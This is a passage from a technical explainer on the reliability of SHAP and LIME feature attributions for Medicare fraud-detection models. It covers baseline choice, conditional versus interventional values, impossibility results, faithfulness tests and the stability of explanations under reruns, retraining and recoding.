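| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caesarean births | 26,284 | 0.890 | 0.932 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 0.832 | 0.538 |
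| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.883 | 0.983 |
| Early-stage diabetes | 520 | 0.791 | 0.917 |

On the retinopathy data, LIME's surrogate model agreed with the random forest barely more often than chance. Qureshi and colleagues also compared the models' top features with the medical literature, which they describe as a check of face validity only.

LIME can identify features that matter to a model even when its linear approximation fits that model poorly. *An explainable data-local federated learning framework for intrusion detection* reports an example from network traffic in healthcare systems. LIME's linear model reproduced only about a third of the variation in the detection model's output (R² = 0.332). Yet replacing the feature that LIME ranked first cut the predicted probability by 0.382 on average, compared with 0.091 for a random feature. The researchers advise reading LIME's weights as an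 approximate ranking.

A stand-in model can match the original model's scores and still misrepresent how the original works. If volume and distance always rise together in the data, a stand-in that uses distance will reproduce every real provider's score even though the original uses volume.

### The baseline sets the question

The values 40, 30 and 0 came from comparing the flagged provider with one that had none of the three features. Suppose instead that the provider belongs to a specialty where high volume is normal. The baseline is now A = 1 and B = C = 0, which scores 30. Switching A to the flagged provider's value changes nothing, because the baseline already has it. Switching B adds 50 points, whatever order the features are switched in.

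| Baseline provider | Baseline score | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the three features | 10 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| High volume only | 30 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The leading reason changes from volume to coding, although the model, the provider and the score of 80 are the same. Both rows are faithful. The first explains why the score is 80 rather than 10, and the second explains why it is 80 rather than 30.

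Kumar and colleagues connect this to research on how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without stating the alternative. SHAP software has to supply that alternative, and it commonly uses the average score over a set of background records. That average may be an odd comparison. If 10 percent of providers have high volume and 10 percent, independently, use top codes often, the mean score is 13.4, which no provider can receive because the model gives only 10, 20, 30 or 80.

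Investigators mostly want to know why a provider stands out from its peers, so background records from the same specialty and region are a sensible choice. If the baseline were all of Medicare, every large laboratory's panel would start with high volume, which the investigator already knew. But a peer baseline can also mislead. A's share of zero in the second row means that the provider resembles its peers on volume, but the model still depends on A, and without it the score would fall from 80 to 20. If a panel does not name its baseline, the investigator cannot tell how to interpret a share of zero.

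### Interventional and conditional SHAP

A different problem arises when features are correlated. Suppose A and C always occur together, so every high-volume provider has distant patients and no other provider does. A and B remain independent, and each is present in 10 percent of providers. The baseline is now the whole population, whose mean score is 13.4.

The Shapley formula needs v(S), the score when only the features in S are known. There are two common definitions:

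- Interventional: hold the features in S at the flagged provider's values, draw the others from the population regardless of S, and average the scores.
- Conditional: average the scores of only those providers that share the flagged provider's values for the features in S. In symbols, v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

They give different answers only when C is known and A is not:

| Features known | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
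| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| A | 35 | 35 |
| B | 26 | 26 |
| C | 13.4 | 35 |
| A and B | 80 | 80 |
| A and C | 35 | 35 |
| B and C | 26 | 80 |
| All three | 80 | 80 |

Under the interventional definition, learning C changes nothing, because the model does not use it. Under the conditional one, learning that a provider's patients live far away reveals that its volume is high, so the expected score jumps to 35. Averaging over all orders gives these Shapley values:

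| | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional | 37.8 | 28.8 | 0 | 66.6 |
| Conditional | 16.2 | 34.2 | 16.2 | 66.6 |

Conditional SHAP assigns 16.2 points to C, although C is not in the formula. It also now ranks B first, because B comes after A or C in two-thirds of the orders and is credited with the whole interaction in each of them.

An investigator cannot tell from the name "SHAP" which version produced the values on the screen. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their KernelSHAP fills in absent features without regard to the known ones, so it computes interventional values. TreeSHAP with training counts approximates conditional averages, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it cannot assign credit to a feature that appears in none of the trees, so in this example it would return 37.8, 28.8 and 0. A panel would show C's 16.2 points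 only if someone had separately modelled the relationships between the features. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists that extra modelling as a disadvantage of the conditional version, because the required averages are hard to estimate.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which version is right, and Sarpong and Commey describe the two camps. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost all uses, because using conditional values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management. They object that the interventional version runs the model on combinations of features that never occur, which can give correlated features implausibly large shares.

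Suppose a second model replaces A with C in the interaction, so its score is 10 + 20A + 10B + 40BC. Because A and C always occur together, it gives every real provider the same score as the first model.

| Model | Interventional A, B, C | Conditional A, B, C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 + 20A + 10B + 40AB | 37.8, 28.8, 0 | 16.2, 34.2, 16.2 |
| 10 + 20A + 10B + 40BC | 18, 28.8, 19.8 | 16.2, 34.2, 16.2 |

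Interventional SHAP distinguishes the two formulas, but only by scoring providers that do not exist, such as one with high volume and no distant patients. The difference matters to someone checking a record. If the volume figure turns out to be a typing error, correcting it lowers the first model's score from 80 to 20, but the second's only to 60. The models are equivalent for someone studying patterns among real providers, so the conditional values are rightly the same for both.

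Impossible providers are a bigger problem when the model is a trained tree ensemble. Its training data contained no such cases, so its scores for them depend on how the trees happened to split. Kumar and colleagues argue that these scores provide little information about an ordinary case, yet they affect its explanation.

Conditional values have a drawback too, because they depend on which columns the analyst chooses to explain. If the panel leaves out C, the conditional values for A and B are 37.8 and 28.8. If it includes C, B rises to 34.2 and A and C total 32.4, although the model is the same. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a catch-22 and conclude that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of importance.

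In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the interventional and conditional versions are each meaningful for the right purpose. Two experiments support this view. In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on peer-to-peer loans, then let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, in the order given by the attribution. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional order, because the conditional order used some of the resets on features that had little effect on the model.

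The second experiment used gene activity in patients with a blood cancer. The researchers simulated the response to a drug from 40 of 1,000 genes plus random noise, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes at every position in the ranking. A sparse model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, sometimes the wrong one, and conditional values divide the credit among the whole group.

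An investigator who wants to know what produced a flag is in the same position as the loan applicant, so interventional values are the better default. Chen and colleagues also consider them the better default for most uses of explainable AI. Conditional values suit an auditor who wants to know whether a model's predictions correlate with a sensitive attribute that its builders left out, though a simple correlation analysis can often show this too.

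Researchers have also tried to avoid the choice. One approach that Sarpong and Commey describe restricts the interventional calculation to realistic combinations of features. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the value into the model's part and the part that comes from related features. In the example, C's 16.2 points would then be attributed to correlation.

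### The impossibility theorems

The two formulas also illustrate a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). When a single model is trained on collinear features, which carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. Retraining might produce a model that relies on A or one that relies on C. A fixed ranking will be wrong for about half of the models, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model. The paper states that SHAP computes each model's Shapley values correctly. The limit applies to any method that explains one model at a time.

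*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about inferring the model's behaviour near a case from the attribution alone, which bears more directly on how people read a panel. A user might want to know whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the score, or whether the score reacts to that feature at all.

Their theorem covers any method with two properties. The first is that the shares add up to the gap from the baseline. The second applies to models that simply add up one function per feature: each feature's share must be what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both. For any such method and any rule for interpreting its output,

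specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the guaranteed probability of ruling it out when it is absent. Flipping a coin without looking at the model would give 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee better results than this kind of guessing.

For example, suppose a model's only feature is claims per month. A baseline provider with 100 claims scores 10, and the flagged provider, with 500, scores 60, so claims get a share of +50. The score might rise steadily between those points, or it might peak at 70 for 400 claims and then decline. The share is +50 either way, but a few more claims would raise the flagged provider's score in the first case and lower it in the second. The question was about the slope at 500 claims, which the share doesn't measure because it depends only on the scores at the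 two end points.

The theorem applies only to features that can take many values near the case, so it does not cover yes-or-no features like A, B and C. Some of the baseline data must also lie outside the neighbourhood of the case. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a simple bent line elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Tree ensembles do not strictly meet it because their scores move in steps, but the example with 500 claims also works with steps.

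The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so a rule that worked for all but one strange model would still fail. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often SHAP misleads in practice, which Bilodeau and colleagues go on to test. They prove that even for a family of very simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

They also trained ten neural networks on each of five standard tabular data sets and varied each feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients, which measure the slope at the case itself, sometimes did much better but failed in other tests. None of the data came from medical billing and none of the models was a tree ensemble, so the results are a reason for caution with fraud models but don't show how reliable the explanations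 are for them.

They recommend querying the model directly. If the score can't change faster than the features do, about 20,000 queries are enough to tell with over 90 percent sensitivity whether a 5 percent change in any of ten features could move the score by more than 1 percent. For one feature, their formula requires only five queries, which a fraud model can answer in well under a second.

### Features that could not have changed the result

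*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a logic-based definition of relevance to show that exact Shapley values can give credit to irrelevant features and zero credit to relevant ones. The paper calls a set of features sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would become insufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

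We can put one of their small classifiers in billing terms. Suppose a model flags equipment suppliers whose claims are growing fast, and clinics whose patients live far away. A supplier with slow growth and distant patients gets no flag. Distance is irrelevant to that result, because the model never flags a supplier with slow growth. But if all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, the Shapley values are −0.25 for being a supplier, −0.375 for slow growth and +0.125 for distance.

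Distance receives +0.125 because the calculation averages over hypothetical versions of the supplier, some of which are clinics, and distance does matter for clinics. The number is correct as distance's share of the gap between this result and the average. It is misleading if read as showing that distance mattered for this supplier, which is probably how most investigators would read it.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) addresses the objections that such examples are toy classifiers and that other definitions of Shapley values exist. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such examples exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of features, so the problem is not limited to small functions. The proof does not show how common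 the problem is in models trained on real claims, where the inputs are neither all yes-or-no nor evenly distributed.

The critics now attribute SHAP's failures only to the definition of v(S), not to the Shapley value itself. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) propose other definitions that avoid all the known failures, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) builds new scores on one of these. However, according to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), no measure that always gives irrelevant features zero can be computed efficiently in general, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is already intractable for very simple kinds of classifier. Létoffé and colleagues identify some kinds of classifier for which their scores are practical to compute.

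Kumar and colleagues raise another objection that does not depend on correlated features. If a model multiplies together independent features that each have an average of zero, every feature gets exactly the same attribution, even if one value is far from average and the others are close to it. The equal split of the 40-point interaction in the running example is a mild case of this.

### How far the defence goes

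In Huang and Marques-Silva's experiments, the SHAP software almost never ranked features in the same order as exact Shapley values. TreeSHAP avoids this problem for tree ensembles because it computes the values exactly, without sampling. The other criticisms apply even to exact values. For example, exact computation would still give distance a value of +0.125.

The better defence is to choose a baseline that fits the investigator's question. In the billing example, if the investigator compares the slow-growing supplier with one that differs only in growing fast, growth gets the entire −1 and distance gets zero, which is the result Huang and Marques-Silva want. Using a single, realistic comparison provider also narrows the range of inputs over which the model can behave strangely. The shares still depend on two end points, however, so they do not support inferences about small changes.

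### Removing features to see what happens

Theory can't establish how accurately attributions describe a given model, so researchers test them. They usually remove the features the explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. If the attribution is faithful, removing these features should change the prediction more than removing random ones.

In the running example, removing A, B or C lowers the score by 60, 50 or 0 points. The original SHAP values of 40, 30 and 0 are in the same order as these drops and have a correlation of 0.996 with them, compared with 0.36 for the conditional values. A high correlation does not mean that the SHAP values equal the drops. Measures such as the Faithfulness Estimate, which *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes as running from −1 to 1, similarly give higher scores to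 attributions that agree more closely with changes in the model's output.

In the network study with the poorly fitting LIME models, SHAP did as well as LIME on this test. Across 100 cases, replacing SHAP's top feature lowered the predicted probability by 0.383. Both methods still outperformed random choice when the researchers replaced two or three features. Both therefore found features that the model used, although a model that monitors network traffic is quite different from a billing model.

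How well SHAP and LIME describe a model varies a good deal with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested groups of similarly accurate models outside healthcare, using a rank correlation on which random attributions score about zero. On Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.626 and LIME 0.711. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical measurements are correlated, SHAP scored only 0.290 and LIME 0.313. Billing features are also correlated, so the wine figures may be the better guide for a claims model.

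The tests share a weakness with the attributions they check, because "removing" a feature means choosing a value to replace it. If that value comes from the high-volume specialty, removing A has no effect, and the attribution that gives A zero scores better on the test. Removing A without C again creates an impossible provider. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, sensibly addresses the choice of replacement value by repeating its test with ten real reference patients. It also runs SHAP and LIME five times each, with a new set of 30 background patients for every SHAP run.

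*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight definitions of an absent feature on five data sets, including maternal health records and real financial transactions. The deletion test measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the top features are removed, and a lower score is better. The insertion test measures how quickly the model becomes confident as those features are restored, and a higher score is better.

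| Definition of an absent feature | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed at zero | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Fixed at the mean | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Drawn from the data regardless of known features | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Drawn from similar cases (conditional) | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Drawn from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The method that does best on one test ranks second at best on the other, and can rank near the bottom. Results also vary widely between data sets (the 0.11 has a standard deviation of 0.08), so a vendor could truthfully report whichever test favours its product. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that conditional values reflected correlations in the data more than the model's behaviour, as the running example suggests.

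Some studies remove features from the whole data set and measure the change in accuracy. *A Hybrid Explainable AI Framework (HXAI)*, on Alzheimer's disease, drops the features that SHAP ranks highest and records how much classification accuracy falls. This can show that the features matter to the model overall, but not that the explanation of a particular patient's or provider's score is right.

### Tests with known answers

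A more direct check is to explain a model whose workings are already known, such as a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum, the interventional Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so anyone can verify the output by hand.

Chen and colleagues ran a test of this kind on health survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and deliberately left out body mass index. Interventional SHAP correctly gave body mass index an attribution of zero. As in the example of distant patients, conditional SHAP gave the unused feature some of the attribution, because body mass index correlates with waist size and the other inputs. This lowered the shares of the features the model used.

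This differs from a test in which the researchers know how the data were generated, where a wrong answer can come from the model. The simulated drug response was a test of that second type. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model with one that spreads its weights over related genes, interventional SHAP also recovered more of the 40 true genes. The attribution method was the same, so the improvement came from the model. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, on electricity demand, gets its reference answers by applying SHAP to the process that generated the data. A mismatch with those answers could likewise come from either the forecasting model or the explanation method.

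Explanations can also be made to hide how a model behaves, so an agency that buys a fraud model has reason to test the model as well as its attributions.

An analyst can easily test the installed explanation tool by giving it a formula like 10 + 20A + 10B + 40AB in place of the fraud model and running it on real billing records. The formula doesn't use C, so if C's share is clearly above or below zero, the tool is crediting features for their correlations. The shares for A and B then show which baseline the tool uses, which a vendor's documentation may not make clear.

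## Whether the same case gets the same explanation

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under changes that should not matter. It is no guarantee of quality. A tool that listed high billing volume as the top reason for every provider would be perfectly stable, and useless to an investigator. Researchers also use the word for five different properties, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others:

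| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does a rerun give the same result? | Random draws inside SHAP or LIME | Model and provider |
| Do similar providers get similar reasons? | Small details of the provider's data | Model and method |
| Do the reasons survive retraining? | The model | Provider, method and, roughly, the score |
| Do they survive a change of coding? | How analysts group or encode the data | The underlying facts |
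| Do different methods agree? | SHAP or LIME | Model and provider |

Two measures of agreement between explanations are common. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that appear in both of two lists, divided by the number that appear in either. Two top-three lists that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5. Spearman's rank correlation compares the full order of the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If the third and fourth of 50 features swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.9999, but the top-three Jaccard similarity falls to 0.5. The Jaccard score better reflects the change that someone who reads only the top of a panel would notice.

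### Running the same explanation twice

LIME draws random altered copies of the case, and KernelSHAP draws random sets of features and usually a random sample of background records, so both can give a different explanation each time they are run on the same case.

The three-feature example shows how much the background sample can affect SHAP values. With the whole population as the baseline, high volume (A) had a SHAP value of 37.8 and frequent top codes (B) had 28.8. One provider in ten had each feature. Suppose the software draws 100 providers as background, and by chance 15 have high volume, five use top codes often and one does both. The values become 34.8 and 31.3. The gap shrinks from nine points to 3.5, and two features that started closer together could have switched ranks. TreeSHAP doesn't sample sets of features, but a random background would affect it in the same way.

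Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often the order changes. They used four public data sets and five types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. They ran SHAP five times on each case, each with a new draw of 100 background records, a size common in SHAP's tutorials, and compared all ten pairs of runs. In a separate test, they kept SHAP's settings fixed and retrained the model with different random seeds.

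To judge whether a difference was large, they compared it with the differences that simple random models of attributions would produce. By total distance between the two lists of numbers, almost no pair exceeded that benchmark. The rankings were much less steady. These are the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, which had the highest top-three rates:

| Data set | Records | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature |
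| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Income (US census survey) | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | no figure |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Of the four data sets, Give Me Some Credit is the closest to fraud detection because its outcome is rare, with only 6.7 percent of borrowers falling seriously behind on payments. For about two-thirds of its test cases, the top feature was not the same in all five runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the attributions are small and similar in size, so a slight change reorders them, but they do not claim that the rarity of the outcome is the cause. Explanations of confident predictions on this data set sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

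In one extreme case, the model rated a German loan applicant a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. The top three reasons were loan amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in another. Explanations were more consistent for the median applicant in that data set, for whom three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

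These rates probably overstate the problem for a typical fraud model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues used general-purpose SHAP methods even on tree models, to compare all the models in the same way, but a team with a tree ensemble would normally use TreeSHAP. On the other hand, claims models can have far more than 16 features. In a test on heart-rhythm data with 278 features and two neural networks, the top three features differed in 78 to 84 percent of pairs. Each explanation kept ten features, the SHAP library's default, and two runs typically shared only about five of them.

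LIME's explanations varied more between runs than SHAP's in the one direct comparison here. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, reran both methods on a single random forest. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. *OptiLIME* (2020) attributes most of LIME's instability to the random copies and describes an alternative that uses real training records instead. The alternative gives the same explanation every time, but it can approximate the model badly where there are few similar records, as is likely for an unusual provider.

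LIME's settings also affect whether repeated runs give the same explanation. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) explains a gradient boosting model's score for one borrower under two configurations. Repeated runs agreed under well-chosen settings, but each run produced a different linear model when the neighbourhood width and the penalty on large coefficients were poorly chosen.

### Similar providers, similar reasons

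In 2018 Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and found that common methods did poorly by that standard. The usual way to express the requirement is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the explanation can change as the case changes:

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Here x and x′ are two nearby cases, φ is the list of attributions, and the double bars denote distance. A small L means a stable explanation.

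However, the model's scores may themselves change abruptly between similar cases. Suppose A switches from 0 to 1 at 500 claims a month, and two providers that both frequently use top codes submit 499 and 501 claims. The model scores them 20 and 80. Measured against a provider with none of the features, the SHAP values are 0, 10 and 0 for the first provider and 40, 30 and 0 for the second. Any method that gave the two providers similar reasons would misdescribe the model. The fault lies in the choice of a hard cut-off at 500. Different explanations are more worrying when two nearly identical providers get the same score.

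Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list. They add small random errors to a case's numbers, explain each altered copy, and calculate

CIES = max(0, 1 − D / M)

D is the average change in the attributions, and M is the size of the original attributions. Both are weighted sums in which the feature ranked r gets a weight proportional to 1/r. For attributions of 40, 30 and 0, the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so M is 30. If every altered copy gave 35, 35 and 0, D would be 4.1 and the index would be 0.86. With 20 features, the top five get 63.5 percent of the total weight.

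Văduva and colleagues tested the index on customer churn, credit risk and staff turnover, with four types of tree-based model. Explanation stability depended on the complexity of the model and on whether they had used SMOTE, a technique that adds synthetic examples of the rare outcome to the training data. The index separated stable from unstable explanations better than an unweighted version in all 24 combinations. This result doesn't show whether stable explanations are better, and even a tool that gave every provider the same reasons would score a perfect 1.

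The added errors are also proportional to each value. This suits a dollar amount, which may be off by 2 percent, but not a diagnosis code, where a mistake produces a different diagnosis.

### After the model is retrained

Agencies have to retrain fraud models as schemes change. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* defines a Rashomon set as all models whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error.

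Suppose that high volume (A) and distant patients (C) always occur together. After retraining, the model might use C wherever the old one used A:

| Model | Flagged provider's score | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 + 20A + 10B + 40AB | 80 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10 + 20C + 10B + 40BC | 80 | 0 | 30 | 40 |

Both models give every real provider the same score, but 40 points of credit move from volume to distance. The rank correlation between the two explanations is −1, the lowest possible value. Both explanations are faithful, because each correctly describes its own model. If the investigator flagged this provider in March and again in June, the case file would contain two different leading reasons, even though neither the provider nor the quality of the model had changed.

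Real models with nearly identical accuracy can also rank features differently. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 data sets. In its example data set, two models with nearly identical accuracy rank the same feature first and 11th of 20. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on their two small data sets, while rerunning SHAP changed them more on the two large ones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) found that the measured difference between explanations also depends on how researchers tune the models and which similarity measure they choose.

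### Rare outcomes

Fraud is rare, so analysts often raise the share of fraud cases in the training data. Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, tested how this kind of change affects explanations. Their data covered about 1.4 million patients in UK primary care, of whom 0.6 percent developed lung cancer. They trained three types of model on samples of equal size, with the share of cancer cases ranging from 50 percent down to the original 0.6 percent. They explained each model's predictions for the same 100 patients and compared the top ten features with those from the balanced version.

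The stricter measure, rank agreement, divides the number of features in the same position on both lists by the number on either list. Rank agreement between the balanced model and the one trained on the original mix was below 10 percent for both SHAP and LIME, whatever the type of model. For one patient with cancer, LIME's coefficient for age fell from 0.15 to 0.01.

Rank agreement is a strict measure. If the tenth feature moves to first place and the others each move down one, the agreement is zero, although the lists contain the same ten features. Rai and colleagues also report no comparison between two models trained on the same mix, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from imbalance and how much from retraining alone. Some of the change in explanations surely reflected real differences between the models. One model trained on the original mix had learned an erratic relationship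 between age and cancer risk, while the balanced version had learned a steady rise. But the random forest predicted about equally well at every mix, and its explanations changed too. An agency that rebalances its training data can therefore change the reasons on its panels even if accuracy does not fall.

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, come closer to isolating the effect of rarity. They set the share of defaults in the training data at levels between 1 and 30 percent, and retrained each model 25 times at each level on new samples of the same size. They focused on models that penalize mistakes on large loans more than mistakes on small ones. These models' explanations were significantly less stable than those of ordinary models, particularly when defaults were rare. A fraud model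 that weighted providers by the money at stake would have much the same design, so an agency would have reason to run this test before adopting one.

Few tests have used healthcare fraud data. In *Explainable AI for Institutional Fraud Decisions*, Rasel, Razib and Zadid (2026) used a public data set of 5,410 providers, derived from Medicare claims, with 9.3 percent of them labeled as fraudulent. They trained three types of model and compared SHAP rankings across three random splits of the data. They report stable explanations, with total claim amount, number of patients and variety of diagnosis codes always near the top. They found the explanations less stable for credit card fraud.

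This is weak evidence. The paper appeared in a minor journal, and it defines stability as a rank correlation but does not report the value. The rankings are also averages over all providers, so they can stay the same even when the reasons for individual providers change, and investigators read the individual reasons. The credit card data has anonymised features and a fraud rate of only 0.17 percent, so the contrast between the two sectors could have several causes.

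### When the data are coded differently

Before training a model, analysts decide how to represent each fact. A patient's age can be an exact number or a band such as 65 to 74. Claims contain thousands of diagnosis and procedure codes, so analysts routinely group them.

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed that the way features are represented can change an explanation a good deal. They retrained an income model with ages in bands and compared the SHAP rankings for each person. Age moved by as many as 20 places for some people, and where it had been first, it often fell by three to five. When they left the trained model unchanged and put only its inputs into bands, age fell from first place to fifth for one person. In a model of public health insurance coverage, merging the White and Black categories reduced the importance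 of race almost to zero.

They also showed that someone could exploit this. They used an optimisation program to choose the age bands that pushed age as far down the list as possible, subject to a check that the attributions still added up to the right yes-or-no prediction. At least 88 percent of the explanations passed. A vendor that wanted to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature would not have to alter the model.

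Patel's study adds a control that earlier work lacked. If an explanation changes after the analyst puts ages into bands, some of that change may just be the random variation between runs. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on US census records from 1994 to predict whether a person earned over $50,000, and then froze it. The test replaced each age with the midpoint of its band, using three, five or ten bands of equal width or with equal numbers of people. Patel explained the same 120 people each time and divided the change in age's attribution by the typical change between two runs on the original data:

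| Age bands | KernelSHAP: change relative to rerun noise | LIME: change relative to rerun noise | People whose predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same predicted class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.3% | 85% |
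| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 45% |

SHAP's change was larger than its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's was larger in only two. LIME's noise was about six times as large as SHAP's and could hide a real effect, so this result doesn't make LIME the safer choice. SHAP values, unlike LIME's, must also add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so any change in the output has to appear in them.

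The ratios look large partly because KernelSHAP's noise was tiny. Even with three equal-width bands, the median change in age's attribution was about 0.02 on a probability scale, or 5 percent of the total credit. In every condition, the rankings had a median correlation of at least 0.979 with the original, and the median person's top three features stayed the same. An investigator who used the panel as a shortlist would not have noticed the change, but one who reported the size of age's contribution would have given a different number.

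Patel's steady rankings are compatible with the 20-place jumps that Hwang, Bell and colleagues found. Patel reports medians for a fixed model with 12 features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues report the largest changes, from retrained models in which each category had its own column, so the rankings were much longer and features could move further.

Patel also proves that for KernelSHAP, putting the input into bands is exactly the same as explaining the original model for a person with the banded age, against background records with banded ages. SHAP therefore correctly explained a slightly different input. The same mechanism can apply to claims, although Patel's figures can't be carried over because the experiment covers one feature of one data set. Three equal age bands from 0 to 100 would put most Medicare patients in the top band, and a model could then make little use of the difference between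 a patient of 68 and one of 90.

Billing codes create a further problem because splitting a feature by code also splits its credit. In the invented panel for the catheter supplier, growth in catheter claims had a share of 0.34, ahead of distant patients with 0.21 and a recent change of owner with 0.12. Suppose analysts replace the growth figure with separate figures for three catheter billing codes, the score stays the same, and the three figures divide the credit equally. Each then gets about 0.11, and growth drops from first place to third or lower. Analysts can avoid this by adding up the shares of columns that describe the same thing, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues do for race.

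By default, LIME's standard software groups the values of every numerical feature by quartile of the training data, even if the model uses exact values. Patel had to turn this off to run a fair test. An investigator comparing LIME panels from two vendors would need to know which setting each vendor uses.

### When SHAP and LIME disagree

In 2022, Krishna and co-workers found that explanation methods often gave different reasons for the same prediction, which they called the disagreement problem. They also found that practitioners used rules of thumb to choose between the methods.

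When SHAP and LIME explain the same case differently, often both are correct. For the provider with a score of 80, narrow LIME gave 60 for volume and 50 for top codes, while SHAP with a high-volume baseline gave 0 and 50. Volume was therefore the top feature in LIME's list, and top codes was the top feature in SHAP's. An investigator can use the SHAP list to see what sets the provider apart from its peers, and LIME's to see what would happen if the volume figure were wrong.

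*Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection* (Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues, 2021) compared SHAP and LIME on credit card fraud. The two methods gave similar top features but in different orders. The paper also treated the ten most important features of a simple logistic regression as the truth, and LIME matched seven of them while SHAP matched eight. That difference means little, because these comparisons used a single transaction and a more complex model may correctly rely on different features from a logistic regression.

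SHAP and LIME can agree and still both be inaccurate. Both usually have the model score some unrealistic cases (in the census data, for example, a 17-year-old with a doctorate), so odd model behaviour on those cases can distort both explanations in the same way.

### What the remedies fix

Drawing more samples reduces the variation between reruns. When Hwang, Lee and colleagues raised the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49 to 19 percent. On the diabetes data, they used all the training records and every possible set of the eight features, and the differences almost disappeared. On German Credit, which has 16 features, 9 to 13 percent of pairs still differed for most methods even with all the training records, because the software sampled only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible sets of features.

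Using more samples takes more time. Psychoula and colleagues needed 120 seconds to explain one score from a gradient boosting model with 600 background records, and 242 seconds with 4,000. For such models, TreeSHAP avoids both the delay and the sampling of feature sets. If the agency also uses the same background records every time, no part of the calculation is random.

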